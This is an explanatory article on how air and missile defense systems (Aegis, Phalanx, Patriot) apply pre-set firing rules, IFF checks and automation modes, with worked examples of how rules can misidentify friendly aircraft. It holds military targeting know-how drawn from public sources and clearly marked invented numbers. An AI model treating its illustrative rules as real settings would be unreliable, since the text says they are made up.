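# Pre-programmed firing rules in air and missile defense

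## How an air defense system decides to fire

Air and missile defense systems combine radars, computers and weapons to destroy aircraft, missiles and drones before they reach a ship, base or city. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of how much control the operators really have, reports that the armed forces of at least 89 countries use such systems. Many of the systems can engage targets by firing rules, which are conditions on radar and identification data that people set in advance, such as a minimum speed combined with a heading toward the defended ship. When an object meets the condition, the system recommends, prepares or carries out an engagement. Three American systems have worked this way since the 1980s: Aegis, the combat system of the U.S. Navy's cruisers and destroyers; Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that protects a ship at very short range; and Patriot,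 the U.S. Army's mobile missile system.

Depending on how the crew has set the system, it either needs a human to approve each shot or fires unless a human stops it. Mistakes are possible in either mode. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a U.S. Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Such errors can arise at any step between the first radar echo and the launch.

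### From first echo to launch

When a warship's radar detects something flying toward the ship, a single echo gives little more than a position. The computer therefore combines successive echoes with reports from other ships and aircraft to form a track, a running record of one object's position, speed, height, heading and any identification reply. Every later step uses the track, so errors in it carry through to those steps. *Overview of Platforms and Combat Systems* (Bath, 2020), an engineer's account of U.S. Navy ships, describes the usual faults: objects without tracks, tracks that match no object, tracks that break off, and tracks with conflicting identities. The computer also has to smooth the radar measurements. Heavy smoothing predicts a steady flight path well but reacts late to a turn, while light smoothing follows the turn but makes long-range predictions erratic. Operators direct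 the radar's effort and sort out doubtful tracks, and the computer does nearly everything else.

The system next classifies the tracked object as an aircraft, a cruise missile, a ballistic missile, or debris. The computer compares the object's motion with stored data on each type, and an operator may question the result if time allows. Classification matters because firing rules for a missile can be far more permissive than those for an aircraft.

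Identification is the separate decision about whether a track is friendly, hostile or unknown. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-01*, the American military's joint guidance on countering air and missile threats (the 2017 edition, since replaced), divides the evidence into two kinds. Positive identification relies on something observed about the object, such as a coded radio reply or a visual sighting. Procedural identification relies on behavior. An aircraft that keeps to an agreed corridor, height and time counts as friendly, and one that strays may count as hostile. An authorized person normally assigns the label. Aegis and Patriot can also assign it automatically, which saves work when the sky is crowded, but the Joint Chiefs warn that this can lead to firing on friendly forces or civilians, or to "inadvertent protection for the enemy."

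The computer then ranks the tracks, mainly by how soon each could reach the ship and how close it would pass. It compares each track's motion, type and identity with the stored rules, which Bath calls "doctrine," and works out which weapons could stop the object. *The shield of the fleet* (Watermolen, 2025) reports that Aegis operators ordinarily select the weapon, while the computer calculates the timing, intercept point and firing parameters.

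Someone must also have authorized the shot. The Joint Chiefs distinguish commit authority, which lets a unit prepare an engagement, from engagement authority, which lets it fire. A crew may therefore point its fire control radar at the object while a headquarters elsewhere still decides whether to shoot. If the unit loses all communications, its own commander decides. The guidance calls this "autonomous" operation, but the term does not refer to automation. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004) explains that in a Patriot battery, one officer identifies the target and decides whether to fire, and an assistant fires.

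Before launch, the computer loads target data into the missile. After ignition, some missiles fly on their own, while others keep receiving target updates or steering commands from the ship, which may let the crew call off the attack. In American and NATO orders, "cease fire" stops new launches but lets missiles in flight continue, while "hold fire" also requires the crew to stop those missiles if technically possible. If an interceptor covers 15 km at 1,000 m/s, the crew has 15 seconds to stop it.

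### What an identification reply proves

The coded radio question is called IFF, short for identification friend or foe. A transmitter beside the radar sends it, and a transponder on the aircraft replies. RF Cafe's *IFF*, a reprint from an electronic warfare handbook, traces the method to the Second World War and stresses that it works independently of the radar that receives the echo. Civil air traffic control uses a closely related system that shows controllers an aircraft's identity and altitude over its radar track, as European Security & Defence's *Identification Friend or Foe* (2022) explains.

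Military aircraft can answer in several modes. Mode 1 is unencrypted. Mode 4, the encrypted mode that crews used in 2003, dates from the 1960s. The manufacturer RTX reports that the U.S. program office stopped generating Mode 4 keys in June 2020 and required a move to Mode 5.

A correct encrypted reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, since it needs the current key to produce one, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile. The transponder may have failed or hold the wrong key, or the fault may lie in the equipment that sends the query. Breaking Defense's *Just Like Top Gun* (2020) notes that pilots also switch transponders off to avoid giving themselves away. Airliners carry no military codes, and according to the Joint Chiefs, many small friendly drones have no IFF and look much like hostile ones.

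The U.S. Army's *FM 44-46*, a manual for crews of portable missiles, describes the sounds the weapon makes after an IFF query, none of which means "hostile." The gunner hears one long tone, for "possible friend," after an unencrypted reply, and a string of short beeps, for "unknown," after a wrong reply or none. No tone at all indicates a defective or disconnected IFF set.

Failure to answer an identification signal is good evidence of an enemy only where nearly every friendly aircraft answers and few neutral aircraft fly. *Naval Ordnance and Gunnery*, an older naval textbook, reasoned that an enemy reveals himself by not answering because he carries no identifying equipment. But if an area has 100 friendly aircraft and one enemy, and 2 percent of the friendly sets fail, on average three aircraft will not answer, and two of them will be friendly. Breaking Defense gives a stricter standard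 for fighter pilots, who need both a "lack of friendly" and a "positive hostile" before they engage.

### Orders, firing rules and modes

Rules of engagement are orders to people about when and against whom a force may fire. They use concepts such as hostile act and hostile intent, which require judgment. Commanders tighten or loosen the rules through a weapons control status. Under "free," crews may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly; under "tight," they may fire only at tracks they have identified as hostile; and under "hold," they may fire only in self-defense or on a direct order. An aircraft's failure to answer an identification friend or foe (IFF) query can therefore be enough to permit firing under "free" but not under "tight."

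An air defense system fires according to rules that can refer only to the data in a track. For example, a ship captain's orders may permit firing on anything that shows hostile intent. Radar cannot measure intent, so the crew might write a rule that covers any track closing on the ship at more than 250 m/s, below 100 m in height, within 20 km and without a friendly reply. This rule uses flight behavior as a substitute for intent. Whoever writes it has to judge whether the substitute is a good one, because the captain's orders do not settle that.

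The mode determines what happens once a track meets the firing rule. In manual mode, an operator picks the target and orders each engagement, using the computer for calculations. In semi-automatic mode, the system prepares the engagement but does not fire until a human authorizes it. In automatic mode, it fires on tracks that meet its rules unless a human stops it. The same software can offer both semi-automatic and automatic modes. According to *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, a chapter from a Navy training manual, the Ship Self-Defense System, which the Navy fits to carriers and amphibious ships, either recommends engagements to operators or fires the weapons itself.

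Accounts of accidents often fail to distinguish between orders, rules and modes, though any one of them can be at fault without the others. A crew in semi-automatic mode with a badly written rule receives bad recommendations and may approve them. A system in automatic mode with a narrow rule may fire fewer wrongful shots than that crew. Crews can also automate identification separately from engagement. FM 44-15-1, a 1987 U.S. Army manual, lists automatic and semi-automatic modes for Patriot's engagements, and automatic and manual modes for its identification. An officer who approves every shot may therefore still be relying on an identification that the system made automatically.

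Automatic mode is a form of supervisory control, in which the machine acts while a human monitors it and intervenes when needed. Another Army manual, archived at The Black Vault, describes a command system for engagements as "allowing for human intervention in the process if necessary." The Joint Chiefs also expect operators to "manage by exception" and remind them that automated systems are not infallible.

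### The time budget

Navies and armies accepted this arrangement mainly because of speed. Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with low-flying missiles in 1967, and Bode and Watts connect the development of Phalanx to the alarm that followed. In *Battle Group Operations* (1981), Phillips describes a fleet that detects a missile 100 nautical miles away, flying at three times the speed of sound. The fleet has under three minutes to form a track, identify it, judge the threat, decide whether to engage and with which ship, pass the order, aim the fire control radar, compute a trajectory, launch, guide the interceptor, check the result and fire again after a miss. It may have to do this for several dozen missiles at once.

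A missile that skims the sea allows much less, because the curve of the Earth hides it. RF Essentials gives the distance to the radar horizon as √(2 × R × k × h), where R is the Earth's radius of 6,371 km, k is 4/3 to allow for the slight bending of radar waves in air, and h is the antenna's height in kilometers. With h in meters this comes to 4.12 × √h kilometers. The target's height adds a term of the same form:

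distance in km ≈ 4.12 × (√antenna height + √target height)

A radar antenna 16 m above the water can detect a missile flying at 4 m from about 25 km away (4.12 × (√16 + √4)). The missile covers that distance in 82 seconds at 300 m/s and in 25 seconds at 1,000 m/s.

The interceptor's flight takes up part of that time. Suppose it averages 1,000 m/s and must meet the missile at least 5 km from the ship. Suppose also that the crew wants time for a second shot and needs five seconds to see whether the first one hit.

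| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 1,000 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time from first sight to impact | 82 s | 25 s |
| Time to decide, with one shot | 61 s | 15 s |
| Time to decide, with room for a second shot | 48 s | none |

Against the faster missile, the ship would have to launch its first interceptor before the target came over the horizon. Losing the second shot greatly reduces the chance of stopping every missile. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the ship has n attempts at each of m missiles, Bath gives the chance of stopping them all as [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ]ᵐ. For five missiles and p = 0.7, that is 17 percent with one attempt each and 62 percent with two. The formula treats the attempts as independent, which Bath calls a simplification and which favors the defender. Other ships or aircraft may see the missile sooner. Unusual air conditions can also carry radar beyond the normal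 horizon, as RF Cafe's *Radar Horizon Line of Sight* points out, but a captain cannot count on them.

Bertuccelli roughly estimates that Patriot needs 50 to 100 seconds before it can fire: 20 for detection, 10 to 60 for the officer to verify and identify the target, and 20 to choose a launcher and load the missile. That is short enough for an Iraqi Al Samoud missile, whose flight lasts three to four minutes by his estimate. Against the sea-skimmers above, the officer's step alone could take up to 60 of the 61 seconds available in the slower case, and at least 10 of the 15 in the faster one.

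Bode and Watts argue that under such pressure the right to approve a shot becomes, in practice, a brief chance to veto it. They are right that an operator can check very little in 15 seconds. Even so, if the operator does nothing, the system holds fire in semi-automatic mode and fires in automatic mode. In both modes, operators are prone to automation bias, which means they rely too heavily on a machine's output and so act on its wrong advice or miss what it does not report.

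Aircraft can be hard to identify because an airliner, a returning friendly bomber and an enemy bomber can share the same speed, height and heading. The crew needs time to call on the radio, check flight schedules or ask another unit. By the same formula, an airliner at 10,000 m rises above the ship's horizon about 430 km away and, at 250 m/s, takes 29 minutes to arrive. Few radars could detect it that far away, but the crew still has minutes to make these checks. An attacker can take away much of that time by flying low. At 100 m and the same speed, an aircraft appears 58 km away, less than four minutes from the ship.

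The U.S. Joint Chiefs normally leave the decision to engage a ballistic missile to the unit that fires, and keep the decision on enemy aircraft with a sector commander or higher. The U.S. Army's 1997 manual *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* instructs crews to fight ballistic missiles in automatic mode because operators have so little time to decide. These rules depend on correct classification. If the computer classifies a friendly aircraft as a missile, as a Patriot did with a Tornado in March 2003, the crew applies the rules for missiles and acts just as hastily as it would against one.

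## Firing rules on warships: Aegis and Phalanx

On an Aegis ship, the crew writes the firing rules and the captain decides when to switch them on. The Navy calls such a rule a doctrine statement. Here "doctrine" means an instruction that a computer carries out, rather than its usual sense of a military's general teaching on how to fight. A Phalanx crew has far less to write, because the gun's software tests a target's motion against a few criteria.

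### What a doctrine statement contains

The Navy's earlier combat system kept its tracks of surrounding objects and some simple decision software on one computer. Aegis maintains the tracks on one computer and applies the ship's doctrine to them on another, called Command and Decision, as the naval historian Norman Friedman explains in Defense Media Network's *Aegis Air Defense System at Thirty*. According to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021), the radar can handle more than 100 targets, too many for a few people to examine one by one.

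An operator enters each doctrine statement at a console in "if-then" form. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery 2019), a Naval War College paper, takes its list of possible conditions from a 1987 article by John Gersh. A statement can test an object's position, height, course and speed, whether it is closing, and how near the ship it will pass. It can also test the object's identity, its IFF reply, and whether it is in the air, on the surface or under water. Every condition on the 1987 list is either a measurement or a label that a person or another rule has already attached to the track. Newer versions of Aegis may test more.

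Some doctrine statements filter or identify objects instead of triggering fire. Friedman mentions filters that keep the computer from wasting capacity on slow-flying seabirds. Bath describes "identification doctrine," which sets what further evidence the system needs in a given situation before it identifies a target. A mistake in either kind can do harm before any firing rule applies. For example, a filter that drops everything slower than 30 m/s would remove slow drones along with the birds.

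Doctrine is also the main way background knowledge enters the computer. Bath wrote in 2020 that combat systems made little numerical use of intelligence reports or the general situation when interpreting radar data. An officer who learns that the enemy's aircraft are all on the ground that day can rewrite a rule or treat its output with more suspicion, but the computer will not lower its own estimate of the danger. Tracks from other ships also cause difficulty because they arrive with varying delays and gaps, and because ships of different generations use different rules to assign identities.

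### Four settings, mixed by threat

*Army of None* (2018), Scharre's book on autonomous weapons, gives the fullest public account of how crews use these statements. Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst, visited the Navy's Aegis training center in Dahlgren, Virginia, and interviewed its commander, Captain Pete Galluch.

Aegis has four settings for engagements. In Manual, people carry out each step against a track themselves. In Semi-Auto, the computer does some of the calculations needed to aim and launch, and a human makes the final decision. Auto SM automates more of the preparation but is also semi-automatic, despite its name, because it fires only after a human takes a positive action. Only Auto-Special is automatic. Once the captain has activated it, the system fires on any track that meets its conditions unless someone intervenes.

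The last three settings belong to individual doctrine statements, so a ship can use several at once. Scharre's example is a captain who applies Auto SM to aircraft and Auto-Special to cruise missiles, which give less warning. If the system on that ship misclassified an aircraft as a cruise missile, it could fire without anyone's approval. Reporting only that a ship was "in automatic" therefore leaves out the important part, which is the type of target the setting applied to.

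Rich Calabrese, a director at Lockheed Martin, which builds Aegis, told The War Zone in *Everything You Ever Wanted To Know About The Navy's Ever-Evolving Aegis Combat* that the system could in theory always have run fully autonomously, and that crews choose how far to trust it. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a Navy specification for shipboard manuals, also treats automation as a choice. It calls for manuals to explain how crews insert doctrine by hand to "adjust and select automated system reactions."

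### From draft to activation

Work on a ship's doctrine begins months before the ship sails. A doctrine review board, made up of the officers and senior enlisted sailors who work on Aegis, studies the planned missions, the region and the intelligence on likely threats. It then recommends statements to the captain. A destroyer bound for the western Pacific may need different statements from one bound for the Persian Gulf, since Chinese and Iranian missiles differ. Montgomery adds that crews should update their statements when they change regions.

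The board groups the statements into packages. Packages for ordinary conditions are meant for when the crew has time to evaluate each track. Packages for a saturation attack, in which more threats arrive than the operators can handle, may include Auto-Special, and Galluch described arranging them so that one button activates the whole set. Packages are convenient, and they are also easier to test. Ten statements that a captain can switch on separately allow 1,023 combinations, and no crew will test them all. A fixed package is one combination, so the crew can check in advance how its statements overlap.

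On arrival in the region, the crew tests the doctrine statements against real traffic. It first prevents any launch with the Fire Inhibit Switch, a hardware cutout operated by a key. The weapons receive no firing voltage when the key is out, or when it is in and the light is red. Turning the key to the right turns the light green and makes the weapons live. With the firing voltage cut off, the crew activates its doctrine and checks whether the system would have fired on any airliners, fishing boats or unusual weather.

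This test is sensible but limited. If none of 1,000 tracks meets a firing rule, the true rate of false matches could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, using the usual 95 percent upper limit for an event that has not yet occurred. That limit applies only to similar traffic. Peacetime traffic includes few damaged fighters returning fast and low without working radios, and Scharre points out that the test cannot reproduce war. The test also does little to show whether the rules would catch a real missile, because one is unlikely to appear.

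Only the captain may activate weapons doctrine, unless the captain has delegated that power beforehand, in written orders, to the tactical action officer, who directs the ship's fighting when the captain is elsewhere. Galluch had 18 years of experience and had served on three other Aegis ships before he took command of one. He told Scharre that he was comfortable sailing in the Gulf for months with no doctrine active, as long as it was tested and ready, because a captain can activate it in seconds.

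He thought manual control worked against one or two missiles but would not always be enough. A watch of ten or twelve people may also be controlling fighters, launching a helicopter and shooting at patrol boats, and they can miss a missile that comes in from another direction.

Scharre concludes that doctrine captures the captain's intent and that Aegis crews supervise their automation unusually well. He has good grounds for the first claim, since the captain both approves the rule and is responsible for the shot. But the captain approves the rule based on what the crew knew at the time, perhaps months earlier, and the rule then applies to tracks that nobody had in mind.

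The Aegis operators Montgomery interviewed lacked the confidence to let the system fire by itself, partly because they did not understand how its doctrine statements interact. She cites a commander who had taught air defense at the Navy's surface warfare school. Galluch, however, said that crews test these interactions. Both accounts could be true, because a board may have carefully examined a package of statements while the sailor on watch has never seen the results. But both rest on a handful of Navy officers, and Galluch was describing a practice he was responsible for teaching.

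Montgomery wants more trust in the machine, and she opens with a fictional attack to explain why. A destroyer is passing a disputed reef in the South China Sea with its Fire Inhibit Switch off and its system set to require permission. When the alarm sounds for incoming supersonic missiles, the crew has under five seconds left. The story is not evidence of how often this would happen, but it does show a drawback of the precautions Galluch described. Each of them takes time, and a crew that expects peace has all of them in place.

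### A demonstration in the simulator

Galluch had a team of qualified sailors run mock engagements for Scharre, who timed them by his watch. In manual mode, the sailors put a simulated track on the screen, worked out a firing solution, turned the key to green and launched in well under a minute. Semi-Auto cut the time by more than half. They also ran the exercise in Auto SM, but Scharre doesn't give a time for it. In Auto-Special, the missile launched within "a handful of heartbeats" of the key turning green, as Scharre puts it.

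The sailors had activated Auto-Special with the key on red, so even then nothing could launch until the tactical action officer turned the key. The officer turned it back as soon as the missile launched. In another run, Galluch let the computer fire and then ordered the crew to abort. A sailor pressed a button, and a few seconds later the simulated missile destroyed itself in flight.

Scharre took this as evidence of tight human control, and for a single target it was. But the key stayed on red until Galluch gave the word, so the crew was in effect approving each shot, which Auto-Special is supposed to make unnecessary. Montgomery likewise observes that the switch turns a system that could act under supervision into one that waits for a person. In a saturation attack, the key would have to stay on green, and no one would have time to turn it back between targets. The sailors also knew that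 the track on the screen was a threat, because Galluch had ordered them to target it. The times therefore measure how fast a crew can shoot once it has decided to. The exercise did not test how long a crew would need to identify an ambiguous track, or whether it would identify it correctly.

### An invented rule set

The Navy does not publish its crews' doctrine statements. The three below are illustrative, and all their numbers are made up. The capitalized names are only for reference.

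- LABEL: IF a track is closing on the ship, below 150 m, faster than 200 m/s and without a friendly IFF reply, THEN identify it as hostile.
- PREPARE (Auto SM): IF a track is hostile and within 40 km, THEN prepare an engagement and wait for an operator to fire.
- FIRE (Auto-Special): IF a track is hostile, within 20 km, below 100 m and due to pass within 2 km of the ship, THEN fire unless an operator stops it.

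Suppose three objects approach. The first is a sea-skimming missile. The second is an airliner, which carries no military codes. The third is a friendly jet returning to its carrier with a failed transponder, flying low to avoid enemy radar.

| | Missile | Airliner | Friendly jet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 300 m/s | 240 m/s | 240 m/s |
| Height | 4 m | 10,000 m | 80 m |
| Friendly IFF reply | none | none | none |
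| Nearest pass to ship | 0.1 km | 3 km | 1.5 km |
| LABEL | hostile | no match | hostile |
| PREPARE | matches at 25 km | no match | matches at 40 km |
| FIRE | matches at 20 km | no match | matches at 20 km |

The rules work as intended against the missile. The ship's radar antenna is 16 m above the water, so the missile comes over the horizon at about 25 km and immediately meets both LABEL and PREPARE. An operator then has about 16 seconds to approve a shot before the missile reaches 20 km, where FIRE launches without approval. The system does not mark the airliner as hostile because it flies above the height limit in LABEL. If the board had left out that limit, the system would have marked every airliner flying toward the ship as hostile, since airliners do not send a military reply.

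The friendly jet meets every condition. It rises above the horizon at about 53 km, and LABEL marks it hostile. At 40 km, PREPARE presents it to an operator as a target. The operator then has 83 seconds to identify it before it reaches 20 km and FIRE launches an interceptor. The interceptor travels at 1,000 m/s and reaches the jet in about 16 seconds, so someone would have to recognize the mistake and press the abort button within that time.

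None of these rules is foolish on its own, but the way they connect causes a problem. FIRE appears to require a lot of evidence, since a track must be hostile as well as low, near and headed close to the ship. But LABEL classified the jet as hostile largely because it was low and closing, so FIRE counts much of the same evidence twice. The only other support for the label is the jet's speed and its silence. The board may have intended LABEL to prompt operators to take a closer look, but FIRE treats the label as an established fact.

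The overlap between PREPARE and FIRE creates another problem. Suppose the operator is doubtful and declines to shoot at 30 km. The jet is still labeled "hostile," so FIRE, as written, matches ten kilometers later and launches anyway. To prevent that, the operator has to change the identity, deactivate FIRE or turn the key. Neither Scharre nor Montgomery explains which statement Aegis follows when two match the same track, and the example assumes that the more automatic one prevails. An operator who assumed the opposite would think that declining to shoot was enough to prevent a launch.

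The board could change the rules to spare the jet, but each change would weaken the defense against missiles. Raising the speed limit in LABEL to 250 m/s would also spare any missile flying at 240 m/s. Narrowing the 2 km in FIRE to 1 km would mean the ship no longer shot automatically at a missile bound for a neighbor 1.5 km away. Exempting a corridor for returning aircraft would protect only pilots who stayed in it, and would also protect an enemy who found it. Changing FIRE from Auto-Special to Auto SM would give a human 83 seconds to check the jet, with no automatic launch at the end, but the same human, who might be busy with something else, would also have to decide whether to fire at the missile.

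A similar case occurred in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from its own carrier group over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that for weeks beforehand the group had faults in its IFF equipment and in Link 16, the data network that ships and aircraft use to share tracks. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the jets appeared on the cruiser's screens as unknown and that its crew took them for anti-ship missiles. U.S. Fleet Forces Command blamed too little joint training, poor cohesion in the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that people did not press their doubts hard enough. These findings concern the crew's mistaken belief and do not show that a doctrine statement fired the missile.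 However, they show that a crew, like a pre-programmed rule, can misidentify a friendly aircraft when an IFF reply is missing and the flight path looks threatening.

### Phalanx: a few tests of motion

Phalanx engages targets that the longer-range weapons have missed. It combines a six-barreled 20 mm gun with its own search and tracking radars, and it can carry out an engagement without help from the rest of the ship. A 2009 article on NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, describes its targeting logic as three tests: whether the object is coming closer, whether it could maneuver to hit the ship given its heading and speed, and whether its speed falls between a minimum and maximum that the operator can adjust. An object that passes these tests receives a priority, and the software can handle up to six at a time.

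Phalanx does not recognize IFF replies, so when the gun works alone, a correct encrypted reply does not protect a friendly aircraft. The friendly jet in the invented example would pass the tests for a target even with a working transponder, provided its speed fell within the limits, because it is closing and could turn toward the ship.

In the NavWeaps account, the search radar picks up a target at 10 nautical miles, the tracking radar locks on at about 5, and the gun opens fire at about 2. A missile at 300 m/s takes 19 seconds to cover the distance between lock-on and opening fire, and another 12 to reach the ship. At 1,000 m/s, these times fall to under 6 seconds and under 4. *MK 15 Phalanx Close-In Weapons System (CIWS)*, a fact sheet from the Federation of American Scientists, confirms that the operator has a manual override, but there is hardly time to use it against the faster missile.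 The gun also continues automatically. Its radar tracks both the target and the stream of bullets to correct the aim, and the system uses the target's disappearance or sudden break-up to determine whether it has been destroyed before moving to the next.

The crew therefore supervises Phalanx mostly beforehand, by setting the speed limits for targets and deciding whether to put the gun in automatic. Leaving it in standby protects friendly aircraft but leaves the ship without its last defense. USS Stark's Phalanx was in standby when two Iraqi missiles struck the ship in 1987.

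Such crude tests are easier to justify at short range than for a missile that flies 100 km. A friendly aircraft draws fire only if it comes within a few kilometers and heads roughly toward the ship, and anything hostile that does so leaves no time for subtler checks. This justification is weaker around an aircraft carrier, where friendly pilots fly toward the ship every day. It also depends on a narrow list of targets. A minimum speed separates missiles from helicopters very well, but it doesn't work when the crew needs to shoot at helicopters. General Dynamics OTS's *PHALANX Close In Weapon System* (2024), a manufacturer's brochure, now lists helicopters, small boats and surface mines among the gun's targets. The later Block 1B model has a thermal camera for slow or hovering aircraft, so its operators don't have to judge a target by speed alone.

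In the configuration the FAS sheet calls Baseline 2C, the ship's command system controls the Phalanx gun's modes and doctrine. Crews can then apply the ship's rules to Phalanx as well as the gun's built-in tests.

### What remains secret, and recent changes

Secrecy limits how much of this outsiders can check. According to Montgomery, the Navy classifies how often the Aegis radar reports objects that do not exist or misses ones that do. Montgomery suspects the rate is high enough to shake operators' confidence. FAS lists the range of Phalanx as classified, although NavWeaps gives a maximum effective range of 1,490 m for one type of round. The Navy let Scharre watch the simulator but not record the exact commands.

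Watts and Bode (2021), in *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)*, a survey of 28 systems, warn that public descriptions of automation are often vague and sometimes contradictory. For example, the Phalanx brochure describes the gun as the only deployed weapon of its type that can search, engage and assess kills completely autonomously, but the catalogue quotes the maker of the Dutch Goalkeeper, who claims that its gun also performs the entire process automatically. Watts and Bode also say they do not know the rules of engagement under which crews use the systems. Outsiders can learn the form of a firing rule and who may activate it, but to calculate how often a real rule would match a friendly aircraft, they would also need its thresholds, the radar's error rate and a record of the traffic around the ship.

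The Aegis software keeps changing. Bath described a move from Baseline 9 to Baseline 10, with a more sensitive radar, and Calabrese said that newer versions give operators probabilities or reasons for the system's choices. He expects crews to need that help because events move too fast for them to do more than veto the system's choices, an arrangement he called "command by negation." This forecast comes from a manufacturer and is in tension with Galluch's preference for keeping a human in each engagement as long as possible.

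Combat in the Red Sea has led the Navy to apply lessons from experience more quickly. In January 2025 the commander of Naval Surface Forces confirmed that ships there had used a feedback loop 55 times in 15 months to get quick tactical and software updates over the air, according to Defense Daily's *Red Sea Analysis Loop Proves Importance Of Navy Updates Via Over-The-Air Networks* (2025). Janes reported that the captain of the destroyer USS Carney credited specialists ashore with helping his crew adapt its use of Aegis. When an update affects a doctrine statement, the crew's earlier tests no longer cover the rule in use, so the crew has to repeat them during the campaign.

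According to The Aviationist, the Navy spent $55 million to correct deficiencies in Aegis after the Gettysburg shootdown. The total alone is not enough to tell how much of the work concerned the radar, the identification of tracks or the rules that act on them.

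## Firing rules in the Patriot system

A Patriot crew fills in tables with areas of airspace, speeds and priorities, and software that others wrote combines these entries into a decision about each track. An Aegis crew, by contrast, writes if-then statements. The U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), a manual for battery crews, explains the Patriot process in detail. The Army published it before Patriot could shoot at ballistic missiles, and GlobalSecurity's list of *Army Field Manuals* includes a newer Patriot manual from May 2002, ten months before the invasion of Iraq. The 1987 manual is good evidence of how the rules fit together, but its age makes it weak evidence of the settings that crews used in 2003.

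### Classification

Patriot classifies a track by its flight profile (speed, height and path) and other characteristics. The British inquiry into the Tornado shootdown reported that in 2003 one of these was the lack of an IFF reply. Missiles carry no transponders, so the lack of a reply is consistent with a missile. But an aircraft whose transponder has failed cannot show that it is friendly, and it also looks more like a missile.

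In the 1987 manual, operators help classify a track only when it is jamming the radar. The operator compares two traces on a screen and types 0 for an ordinary track, 1 for a jammer that sends back false echoes, or 2 for "don't know." The manual describes no way for the crew to change the flight profiles that the computer looks for.

The Army had reason to doubt the computer's classifications before 2003. A series of operational tests had found that Patriot misclassified tracks, and later software upgrades did not fully correct the fault, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007). (MANPRINT is the Army's program for fitting equipment to the people who use it.) John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot's development from the late 1970s and later studied the 2003 shootdowns for the Army. The British inquiry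 found that the criteria for classifying a track as an anti-radiation missile were too broad.

### Identification by points

The computer assigns each aircraft track an identity by adding up points every few seconds. A track gains points for behaving as friendly aircraft should, such as keeping to a safe corridor or coming from a friendly area. It loses points for entering a prohibited or restricted area, jamming, or suddenly appearing at low height (a "pop-up"). With enough positive points, the track becomes an "assumed friend" or "friend"; with enough negative points, it becomes "hostile"; and anything in between is "unknown." Operators could assign identities by hand, but the Army preferred the automatic method because it was faster and more consistent.

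Crews drew the areas and corridors, entered the speed that counted in a track's favor, and decided whether jamming and pop-ups could count as hostile signs. They could not change the points, but they could choose among three fixed sets in the software, for peacetime, heightened alert and war. The point values are in a classified companion manual.

In an invented example, a friendly jet with a dead transponder is returning from a raid toward an airfield that the battery defends. It has crossed a restricted area and popped up from behind a hill. The wartime set subtracts 20 points for crossing the area and 30 for the pop-up, while the peacetime set subtracts 10 for each. Both sets add 30 points for keeping to a corridor. A track counts as hostile if its total is −40 or lower.

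| Crew's settings | Points | Identity |
|---|---|---|
| Wartime set | −50 | hostile |
| Wartime set, with a corridor along the jet's route | −20 | unknown |
| Wartime set, pop-ups not counted | −20 | unknown |
| Peacetime set | −20 | unknown |

The weapons control status then determines whether the system may fire automatically. Under "tight," the jet is in danger only in the first case, but under "free," which also permits fire at unknown tracks, it is in danger in all four. Crews could also set a separate status for a particular area, such as "hold" over a zone where friendly aircraft refuel.

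A correct reply in Mode 4, which is encrypted, overrides the points. The track becomes a "true friend" even if an operator has labeled it hostile, although an operator can revoke the new label. Unencrypted replies count for less. The Army warned that an aircraft might reply correctly in Mode 3, which civil aircraft also use, and still need an officer to change its label from hostile to friend.

The system makes one more IFF check just before launch. A correct Mode 4 reply cancels the engagement, and a correct Mode 1 or Mode 3 reply puts it on hold. But if the battery's IFF equipment is unavailable, the system skips the check and continues the engagement. A ground equipment failure can therefore remove the last safeguard for an aircraft with a working transponder.

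### What each mode leaves to the crew

Once a track is eligible, the computer works out whether it threatens anything on the battery's list of defended places. The crew enters this list and ranks the places from 1 to 8. The battery itself gets no protection unless someone adds it to the list. To find the time left to launch, the computer subtracts the interceptor's flight time from the time the target needs to reach the place. It puts the most urgent targets at the top of a queue, which it recalculates every second.

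In semi-automatic mode, an operator works down the queue and presses a switch to engage each target. In automatic mode, the system engages them itself. The computer tracks, scores and ranks targets the same way in both modes, so it can make the same mistakes in either.

The 1987 manual divides the work between two people at consoles in the battery's control van. One starts and monitors engagements, and the other makes sure the battery does not engage friendly aircraft. In automatic mode, both depend on the operator override time, which is the minimum period a target stays on the queue before the system fires. The crew can set it anywhere from 0 seconds, which guarantees no time for review, to 30 seconds, in which an aircraft flying at 250 m/s covers 7.5 km.

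During that time an operator can change the target's identity or put a hold on the engagement. After launch, switching off the radar destroys any missiles in flight, but it also erases every track and leaves the battery blind during a fight.

### From the battery to the Air Force

A battalion controls up to six batteries from its own control van, which has no radar and combines the tracks the batteries report. When units disagree about a track's identity and the computer cannot resolve the conflict, the battalion's tactical director decides. The battalion can also change a battery's weapons control status by data link, and the battery's computer accepts the change automatically.

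Batteries rely on the battalion for most of what they know about the wider air battle. The U.S. Army's *Patriot Air Defense System*, a handbook chapter from shortly before the PAC-3 missile joined the system, explains that a battery's data link handles only Patriot's own message format, so the battalion translates between that format and those of other forces. The battalion normally reports to an Army air defense brigade through one data link and two voice circuits, one for identification and one for engagements. If there is no brigade, it can link directly to the Air Force.

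The authority to fire comes from the commander of the joint air forces, usually an Air Force officer, even though Patriot's soldiers belong to the Army. According to the U.S. Army's 1997 manual, this commander controls them in two ways. Standing orders set the rules of engagement, the weapons control status and the conditions for self-defense. An Air Force control center can also direct Patriot's fire during the battle by voice or data link. The Army told its units to expect tight central control to prevent fratricide whenever friendly aircraft dominated the sky.

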